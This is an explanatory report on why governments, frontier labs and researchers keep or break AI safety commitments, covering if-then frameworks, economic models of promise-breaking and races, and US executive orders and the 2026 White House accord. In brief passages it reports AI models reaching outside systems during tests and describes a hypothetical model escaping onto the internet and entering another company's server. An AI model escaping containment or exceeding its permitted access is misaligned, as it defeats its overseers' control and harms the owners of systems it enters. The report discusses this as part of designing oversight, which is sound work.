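# Mismatched time horizons among governments, frontier labs and researchers on AI safety

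## What are the three cycles, and what counts as a safety commitment?

An AI safety commitment is a stated undertaking to do or refrain from doing something to reduce risk from artificial intelligence. Governments make these commitments through laws, executive orders and treaties, and companies make them through public pledges and published policies. The risks include cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Most commitments concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing code or answering scientific questions.

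The people who make, test and revise these commitments work at different speeds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, observes that the best AI systems improve markedly from one month to the next, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Whether this difference causes commitments to fail is an open question. Competition or weak enforcement could be the cause instead. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one, and it would face that pressure even if legislatures moved as fast as software companies. A promise may also lapse because nobody has the power to enforce it.

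### Governments, frontier labs and researchers

Governments include several bodies that work on different schedules. A US president serves a four-year term, members of the House of Representatives serve two years, and a British parliament can last up to five. Legislatures work within these terms, and a US bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends must start again. Agencies write and enforce detailed rules, and their permanent staff often outlast the politicians above them. A president can sign an order in an afternoon, but decisions about who governs and what the law requires come every few years.

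Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Prominent examples include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and China has several of its own. There are few such labs partly because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. A lab's main recurring decision is whether to release its next model, and with what protections. The time between these decisions is a matter of months and varies by company.

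Researchers work in universities, in nonprofits such as METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities), in public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and inside the labs. Their cycle runs from a research question to a published result. It takes months to years, and peer review often makes it longer. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Scientists inside the labs are both researchers and lab employees. They design experiments and publish papers as other researchers do, but they can study a model before its public release, and their employer's release date may determine how long they have. Staff at public institutes are likewise both researchers and government employees.

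### Cycle, time horizon and forecast

Discussions of short-term thinking about AI often confuse cycles, time horizons and forecasts. A cycle is the interval at which an actor's main decisions recur. A time horizon is how far into the future the actor considers consequences when making those decisions. A forecast, here, is a belief about when AI models will acquire dangerous capabilities.

An actor with a short cycle can have a long horizon, and vice versa. A lab that releases a model every few months may have founders who think in decades, while a legislator with a safe seat and a six-year term may care about little beyond next week's headlines. A short cycle might shorten a horizon, for instance if a leader disregards anything after the next election, but that is a claim about behaviour and needs separate evidence.

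Horizon and forecast are harder to separate from the outside, because different combinations of the two can produce the same decision. Suppose two ministers both decline to fund preparations against AI-assisted biological attacks. The first cares about the next thirty years but expects no model to be capable of such help for fifty. The second expects a capable model within five years but cares only about the two years left before an election. Better evidence about AI progress could change the first minister's mind but not the second's, because the second already expects the danger and is leaving it to a successor. A third minister with the same two-year horizon, but who expects a capable model within six months, might well fund the preparations. A dropped commitment is therefore weak evidence about anyone's time horizon without a record of what the people involved expected to happen, and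 when.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does about the results. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stricter safeguards. The promise attached to a threshold is called an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not ready.

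In an invented example of a safety commitment, a company worries that a future model could coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. It cannot test for that directly without making a weapon, so it writes a 100-question exam about laboratory work with dangerous microbes. Working virologists average 70. The company then publishes a rule that if a model scores 50 or more, only research institutions it has vetted may use the model's full biology abilities, automatic filters will screen everyone else's requests, and the company will keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under much tighter security. The company will delay that model's release until these protections are ready. This year's model scores 35, so the company sells it under ordinary terms. Next year's model scores 58, so the stricter terms apply.

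The capability threshold in this example is the ability to coach a novice, and the score of 50 is only a proxy for it. The company has set the score well below the virologists' average so that safeguards would be in place before a model has the dangerous ability. Because the exam is much easier than the task the company fears, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that can may still be a poor adviser, or may have been trained on the same questions. A low score can also understate a model's ability if it did badly only because it lacked the right prompts or tools.

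Better tests exist, but they take longer. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes trials in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps in weapons production, some with a model's help and some without. These trials come much closer to the real danger, but they are also expensive, and in 2024 most testing relied on simpler question sets. Companies have had to act on unclear results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers either saw an early warning alert or could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

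An if-then commitment falls due when a model reaches the threshold, whether that takes six months or twenty years, so people with opposite forecasts can both accept it. Someone who expects the danger soon will expect the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the danger is remote will expect to do little more than regular testing. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents this as one of the main attractions of the approach. It removes one source of disagreement, but differences in time horizon remain. The managers who publish the rule may not be the ones who have to delay a product under it, and a sceptic who signed because the threshold seemed far off may object when a model reaches it early.

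Companies' frameworks vary a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published by December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development, a stronger promise that Anthropic has since withdrawn. Amazon, for example, promised to withhold a model from the public until it had suitable protections, while OpenAI promised to stop developing a model at its highest risk level until safeguards met a set standard. All twelve companies also provided for updating their own policies. Such provisions are hard to avoid when the science of testing is so young, but they allow a company to relax its rules as well as tighten them.

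### Kinds of commitment, from weakest to strongest

Safety frameworks sit in the middle of a range that runs from statements of intent to international law.

| Kind of commitment | Who can withdraw it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Public goal | Whoever announced it | At once, often without notice |
| Voluntary pledge | Each signatory, for itself | At once, at some cost in reputation |
| Safety framework | The company that published it | As soon as it adopts a new version |
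| Executive order | The president who signed it, or a later one; Congress, if it had delegated the power | In a day, by a new order |
| Statute | The legislature; a court can also strike it down | Usually months or years |
| Treaty | Each state, for itself | Usually after a notice period of months or a year |

The commitments in this range run from the least to the most legally binding, but a more binding commitment is not always harder to withdraw. A president can cancel an executive order as fast as a company can rewrite its safety framework. The order is more binding because officials must obey it while it is in effect.

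A public goal is a stated aim that does not bind anyone to a particular step. Google DeepMind set one in its first safety framework, which listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but left the choice of safeguard to be made case by case. The company said it intended to match safeguards to capability levels in a later version.

In a voluntary pledge, named parties commit to specific steps, usually in public and often together. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Seventeen Chinese companies made safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. The most prominent recent case is the accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach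 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, to have an independent auditor assess them, and to form board committees to review the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described its contents as voluntary commitments, and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) noted that its scope and enforcement were unclear on the day. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had already promised them. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Until that happens, a company that backs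 out risks embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the White House, but faces no legal penalty under the accord.

A safety framework is more detailed than most pledges but equally voluntary unless a statute makes it binding. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Developers must explain how they set and assess their thresholds, but they choose the thresholds themselves and keep considerable freedom over what else the framework requires. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with it. Signatories to the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

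An executive order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that a president may amend or revoke any earlier order, whoever signed it. Budget officials and government lawyers normally review drafts first, but a president who skips those steps faces no legal consequence. The main US order on AI safety, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of a new term, in a document that also cancelled 77 other orders and memoranda. That document, reproduced in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also told officials to review what agencies had already done under the cancelled orders.

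A statute is harder to undo, and slower to improve, because the legislature must normally negotiate and pass another one. A legislature can weaken a law without repealing it by postponing its deadlines or narrowing its scope, and an agency can enforce it loosely.

Treaties bind states to one another, and usually reach companies only through national law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Each state that joins must adopt or maintain laws or other measures to give effect to it. The convention enters into force only about three months after five ratifications, including three by Council members, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

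The convention is at the top of the range, but it is not necessarily the most demanding commitment for a frontier lab. It excludes national defence and mostly does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, the stage at which many safety frameworks require their first tests. Each government also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures", and records that choice in a declaration it may amend at any time.

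## Why might differing time horizons make a promise fail?

Circumstances can change between making a promise and having to keep it. The official who made it may leave office, a rival may catch up, or the danger may arrive early. Economists and political scientists have studied failed promises since the 1970s, mostly in monetary policy, taxation and pensions. Only some of their explanations involve short time horizons.

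### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent if it was the best one to make but is no longer the best to keep when it falls due. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government wants nobody to build there, and announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the government pays for the levees.

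Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an inventor has made a discovery, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. A government that cancelled patents for this reason would discourage later inventors, so patent laws fix the period of protection in advance.

The general argument can be made with two periods, in each of which the government chooses a policy and the public makes its own decisions. The public's decisions in period 1 depend partly on the policy it expects in period 2. A government that waits until period 2 to choose that policy will treat the public's earlier decisions as fixed, and so will ignore how expectations of its choice affected them. An optimal plan takes that effect into account. The two approaches give the same result only if expectations do not change what people do in period 1, or if those changes make no difference to social welfare.

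Kydland and Prescott stressed that the failure is "not due to myopia". The government in their model considers the whole future at every step and still gets a worse result than a fixed rule would have given. A longer time horizon would not help it, but a commitment device would. This is an arrangement that penalizes withdrawing a promise or makes it difficult, such as a law against building on the flood plain.

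A frontier lab can face a similar temptation to break a promise. Suppose it promises to delay any model that lacks adequate safeguards. The promise may reassure regulators and attract cautious customers and staff straight away. By the time the lab has a model it should delay, it has already had much of that benefit. If it backs out, people may not believe its next promise, but how much that later loss matters to the lab depends on its time horizon.

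### A model of keeping or breaking a promise

A simple model shows how time horizons interact with enforcement. A lab keeps its promise if

p × L × d^t ≥ g

where g is what the lab gains by breaking the promise now, L is the loss it suffers later if someone catches it, and p is the chance of that happening. The delay before the loss is t, in quarters of a year. The discount factor d is the weight the lab gives to a loss one quarter away, compared with the same loss today. A lab with d = 1 cares about the future as much as the present, and a lower d means a shorter time horizon.

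Suppose g = 10, L = 30, p = 0.5 and t = 4. All numbers in this example are illustrative. A patient lab with d = 0.95 values the expected loss at 0.5 × 30 × 0.95^4, or about 12.2, which exceeds the gain of 10, so it keeps the promise. An impatient lab with d = 0.85 values the same loss at about 7.8 and breaks the promise. With these values of g, L, p and t, a lab keeps the promise if its discount factor is above about 0.90.

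| Illustrative case | Expected loss at d = 0.95 | Expected loss at d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 12.2: keeps | 7.8: breaks |
| Loss comes after 2 quarters | 13.5: keeps | 10.8: keeps |
| Loss comes after 12 quarters | 8.1: breaks | 2.1: breaks |
| Chance of being caught rises to 0.8 | 19.5: keeps | 12.5: keeps |
| Chance of being caught falls to 0.3 | 7.3: breaks | 4.7: breaks |
| Gain from breaking rises to 16 | 12.2: breaks | 7.8: breaks |

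Faster or more reliable enforcement makes the impatient lab keep its promise without changing its time horizon. Weak enforcement makes the patient lab break its promise. With only a 0.3 chance of being caught, even a lab that did not discount the future at all would break it, since 0.3 × 30 is 9.

The model treats a lab as a single calculating actor that cares only about its own gains and losses. Real labs employ people who care how their products affect others. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, make a similar simplification but warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can be self-fulfilling.

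### Elections and long-term costs

The usual explanation for elected politicians' short horizons is that voters have short memories. The economist William Nordhaus modelled this formally in 1975. *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016) explains that voters in the model dislike both unemployment and inflation, but by election day they have partly forgotten the early years of the term. A government that wants to be re-elected therefore stimulates the economy before the vote and deals with the inflation afterwards, even if its politicians are not impatient by temperament. Nordhaus (1989) concluded that the political system as a whole has a short time horizon because voters judge governments on the past.

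Early studies of cycles in unemployment and inflation reached conflicting results. Dubois finds the evidence much more convincing for cycles in taxes and spending, which governments control directly. In several studies the effect was stronger when the government was at risk of losing, and its size also depended on voters' access to news media.

Governments sometimes impose early costs for distant benefits. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) compares pension reforms in the United States and Britain, which both faced the rising cost of an ageing population. The US reform of 1977 imposed costs of more than 0.4 percent of GDP a year in its first four years. In return, officials expected to maintain benefits without another tax rise until 2029. A second US reform, in 1983, also raised taxes early. Britain's 1986 reform postponed most of its costs, and its cuts to earnings-related pensions took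 full effect only in 2010.

A purely electoral theory would predict early investment by Margaret Thatcher, who had a large majority and a divided opposition, rather than by Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, who were first-term presidents with low or modest poll ratings. Jacobs argues that safety from voters allows a government to act but doesn't motivate it to. The motive often comes from organised groups, such as employers and trade unions, which follow distant consequences more closely than most voters do. These groups would rather shift a future cost onto someone else than pay to reduce it. In Britain, power was concentrated enough for the government's allies to do so. In the United States, the groups that stood to lose could block such a shift, so early investment was the more acceptable option.

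If the same logic applies to AI, labs will be most willing to accept safety costs now where they cannot leave later losses to the public. But pensions are easier in one respect, because governments can count the people who will retire in thirty years. Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) treats prediction as a separate problem, alongside electoral risk and whether institutions can make such bargains. The benefits of an AI safety rule are hard to predict, and if the rule works, voters may never learn that it prevented an accident.

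A policy can also lapse because its opponents win power, even if both sides plan for the long term. Suppose, again for illustration, that a policy has a 15 percent chance of reversal each year. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.85^5, or about 44 percent, and its chance of lasting ten is about 20 percent. In practice, the risk is likely to be highest just after elections. A company that expects a reversal has less reason to spend money on compliance, so a rule may become less effective while it is still in force.

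### Slow rules and late knowledge

Even a patient legislature can be too slow. Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. This leaves some rules out of date and some new risks without any rules. In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass and which the centre expects to be difficult to amend.

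The centre also cites estimates that more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective computing power used to train AI by 12 to 15 each year. At that rate, labs would have about 1,700 to 3,400 times as much after three years. A model's abilities do not grow in proportion to computing power, but a law drafted around one generation of models could easily come into force several generations later.

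In the keep-or-break model, slow rules lengthen the delay before a loss, and even the patient lab broke its promise when the loss came after twelve quarters instead of four. Outdated wording can also reduce the chance of punishment, because a lab may do something dangerous that the rule does not cover. To outsiders, either failure could look like short-term thinking by the lab.

Legislators could try to avoid the delay by acting earlier, but they would then know less about the danger. David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The passage, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), adds that once the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the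 later difficulty to people and institutions that now depend on the technology and want it to continue.

The dilemma affects promises as well as laws. A young company gives up little by promising restraint because it has few products to restrain, and it may word the promise loosely because nobody knows what the danger will look like. With an if-then commitment, the company decides on its response early and tests later whether it is needed. This solves part of the problem, but the response still becomes more expensive as customers and investors come to expect each new model.

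Public pressure may not arrive in time to offset these interests. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes regulation as a "lagging brake". People demand oversight once they see harm, but harm tends to surface slowly. Meanwhile, lobbying against regulation grows with investment in the industry. A dramatic event can shorten the delay. Reddy's example is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to exploit software flaws on its own led governments to consider overseeing models before release.

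### Differing forecasts

A promise can also fail because the parties disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and recent forecasts have differed widely. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with about 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly.

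Some forecasting errors were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

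A wrong forecast can lead a lab to underestimate how much it will lose by keeping a promise. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a lab's managers see a 10 percent chance that a model will cross a threshold while they are in charge, and that delaying the model would then mean a loss of 10. The expected loss from promising a delay is 1, so they might reasonably make the promise for a gain in reputation worth 2. If a model crosses the threshold the following year, they face the full loss of 10. The managers may have been patient and sincere when they made the promise and still find that they are unwilling to accept that loss.

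Governments seem more likely than labs to make this mistake if they rely on the forecasters whose predictions Todd found too slow. But Todd compared predictions about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, and company leaders who predicted those well may still misjudge when a model will become dangerous.

### The race explanation

Competition could break promises even among labs that are patient and share the same forecast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

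A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut brings a benefit of about ε × s × e/μ. It also adds about ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. The teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the added risk, which happens at

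s = μ/(e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With μ and e both set to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

Both teams in the two-team race would be better off if they could trust each other to choose full safety, which would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that returned to full safety alone would usually lose the race, and its payoff would fall to 0.125. If enmity were lower, at e = 0.5, both teams would choose full safety. If the teams in the original example knew each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a narrow lead takes more risks.

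The model contains no discounting of the future, so impatience plays no part in the result. Patience might even strengthen the incentive to race. Suppose that breaking a promise brings both a market lead worth 16 and an expected loss of 15 a year later. A lab discounts both by the same amount, so it breaks the promise however much it cares about the future.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, but labs release models repeatedly and several can make money at once. Askell and colleagues also consider this kind of continuing race, and acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about the market. Their argument depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first, since without one a lab loses less by delaying.

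Askell and colleagues argue that, without competition, a company with a long enough time horizon has good reasons to value safety. It will deal with the same customers and regulators again, and an accident would damage those relationships. Competition can turn safety into a collective action problem, in which all the labs would prefer that everyone took more care but none wants to do so alone. Labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, have a lot to gain from mutual cooperation, would lose little by cooperating alone, would gain little by defecting alone, and would all suffer if everyone defected.

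A lab may keep a promise only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose keeping a promise is worth 6 to a lab if its rival also keeps its promise, and 0 if the rival does not. Breaking it is worth 5 if the rival keeps its promise and 2 if the rival does not. With these illustrative numbers, the lab should keep its promise only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the rival will. Repeated dealings can build that confidence, because labs can respond to each other's behaviour. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress may leave little time for this, so a belief that powerful AI is close could weaken cooperation even among patient labs.

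Competition may be most dangerous to promises that nobody enforces. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet Askell and colleagues see no general race to the bottom on safety among them. They attribute this mainly to regulation, legal liability and market pressure, which make a company bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Experts generally consider self-regulation in the US nuclear power industry more successful than Responsible Care, a programme in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose penalties.

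### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about which promises will fail and what would save them.

| Explanation | When promises should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Short time horizons | When the reward for keeping them or the penalty for breaking them is distant, even without rivals | Earlier rewards or penalties |
| Time inconsistency | After the promise has brought its benefits and only the cost remains | A commitment device |
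| Wrong forecasts | When capabilities arrive earlier than expected | Better and more frequent forecasts |
| Competition | When rivals do not match a costly promise | The same obligation for all rivals |
| Weak enforcement | When nobody is likely to detect or punish a breach | Inspections and larger penalties |

Short horizons are easiest to distinguish from competition when one condition changes and the others stay about the same. If a lab kept a promise while it had a comfortable lead, then dropped it when a rival caught up, competition would be the more likely cause. If all labs had the same enforceable duty and still neglected the parts with distant penalties, short horizons would be the more plausible cause. A promise by a public agency with no competitors is another good test of the horizon explanation.

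Changes of government are harder to interpret. A new president who cancels a predecessor's policy may have different goals but care just as much about the distant future. It would be stronger evidence of a short horizon if a government abandoned its own promise as the sacrifices it required came closer, with no change in its goals or in the evidence about the danger.

The causes can also reinforce one another. A lab that expects to be out of business in a year if it falls behind has little reason to worry about a penalty three years away, so competition may shorten its time horizon. Governments can face similar pressure. Reddy argues that fear of foreign rivals drives states to build AI faster and makes them less willing to accept binding international rules, while domestic regulation arrives late.

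The reasons companies and governments give for breaking promises are, by themselves, weak evidence of why they broke them. A company would probably rather blame reckless competitors than admit to impatience, but competitors may really have been the reason. In a case such as Anthropic's withdrawn promise to halt development, it is therefore important to check what rivals had promised, when keeping the promise would have required a sacrifice, and whether anyone could have enforced it.

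## What happens to safety commitments when a government changes?

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both changed governments within fifteen months. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept most of their AI safety policy. Trump replaced Biden in January 2025 and cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office.

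### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. Most had deadlines counted in days from October 30, 2023, when Biden signed it. Five of the most important for safety were:

| Task | Due | Position when Biden left office |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers report on the training and safety testing of very large models | 90 days | The Commerce Department had required some reports but had not finished a rule for regular reporting |
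| Propose a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models | 90 days | The department proposed one in January 2024 but did not finish it |
| Issue rules for agencies' own use of AI | 150 days | The president's budget office issued them in March 2024 |
| Write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely | 270 days | A guide to the risks of generative AI came out in July 2024; guidance on dangerous misuse was still a draft |
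| Draft a national security memorandum on AI | 270 days | Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024 |

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. With no new statute to rely on, Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence. The cloud rule drew on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015, so the order also went to Congress as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023).

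In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that, by its own assessment, agencies had completed every task due in the first year on schedule. But a completed task was often only a first step. For example, the order set a date for proposing the cloud rule but none for finishing it. Agencies could finish reports and internal guidance on time without anyone else's agreement. Rules that bind companies take longer, because agencies must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments. The parts of the order that would have placed lasting duties on AI companies were therefore the least finished when Trump revoked it.

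Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order directing officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan, which appeared on time in July 2025. The plan did address some dangers. The law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), lists export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening among the plan's tools against foreign adversaries.

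The duty of AI developers to report to the government ended with Biden's order, but several of the order's other results outlasted it. Trump's first-day cancellations did not include the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which was a separate document, although he ordered a review of all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days. Trump's budget office replaced the rules for agencies' own use of AI in April 2025, but agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and test high-impact systems before using them. The guide to generative AI risks also remained available, since it had always been voluntary.

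### From safety institute to standards center

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. The department had set up the institute to help carry out Biden's order, but the order did not create it, so revoking the order did not abolish it. By then the institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models before and after release.

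A month after Trump's election, the policy researcher Leicht warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that both the order and the institute were in danger. Leicht argued that safety rules are politically fragile because their costs come well before their benefits, while a new institute arouses much less opposition. On this view, the US institute was vulnerable because it was associated with a contentious order.

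In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center remained the main government contact for companies that agree to have their models tested, but Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that it also gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

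The United States government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a larger role in national security. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to examine Chinese models for security flaws and state censorship. The plan did not give it power to stop a release. In January 2026 a House subcommittee was still collecting information for possible legislation based on the plan, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Because CAISI exists only by a department's decision, new department leaders can change its name and purpose again.

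### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump's administration became more interested in testing AI models during 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model demonstrated its hacking ability. In May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group that could oversee testing of powerful models before their release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called this a potentially significant pivot in its statement *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). Trump signed a new order on June 2. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises the order's goals as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation, and working with companies to protect information systems from attack.

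By September, several labs had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four such cases involving Anthropic's Claude models, and incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The administration responded with the accord of September 29.

News reports differ on the accord's name. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses that name. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day.

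The chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed for their companies, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Most September reports list Musk's company as xAI, but *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026) calls it SpaceXAI, and the White House's December statement lists SpaceX. All three names refer to the same signatory, because SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

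The accord calls for each company to set up four layers of oversight. It originally gave no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Its job | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
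| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Suppose a model escapes onto the internet during testing and enters another company's server. The internal controls should detect this and cut off its access. If they fail, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should judge whether the fix works. Both should report to the board committee, so that a manager in a hurry to release the model cannot easily hide the problem.

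The four layers concern a company's procedures and contain no capability threshold or promise to delay a model. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company had set itself a low standard. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies may define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards this kind of self-regulation as a positive step that leaves questions open.

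Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, but not all of them considered the accord sufficient. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Zuckerberg and Amodei each described it as a start, while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

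### Do dates make delivery likelier?

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgment that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement". There is a reasonable case for this, because without dates a company could claim indefinitely that it was still looking for an auditor. From January 1, 2027, journalists and officials can ask each of the six whether it has hired one. In the keep-or-break model, a deadline makes people more likely to notice a failure and brings the embarrassment sooner. All the dates also fall about two years before the next presidential inauguration, so a lab that misses them cannot blame a change of president.

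But the dates add no penalty for missing them, and they apply mainly to the easier steps. A company can hire an auditor within four weeks, especially if it already works with one, but the auditor needs much longer to test the company's controls, and the companies set no date for finishing that work. Some of the promises are also weaker than others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "committed" to having minimum internal standards but only "will aim" to have the board committees meet.

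Even if all six companies meet every deadline, it will be hard to tell whether the deadlines made a difference. Companies tend to agree to dates they already expect to meet, and some of the promised steps were under way before the accord. Biden's order, the nearest precedent, had a good record on deadlines, but it gave tasks to agencies the president could command, and the most demanding rules were still unfinished after fourteen months. It would be better evidence if a company with no external auditor in September hired one in December, or if an audit led a company to change a release.

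### Britain after the 2024 election

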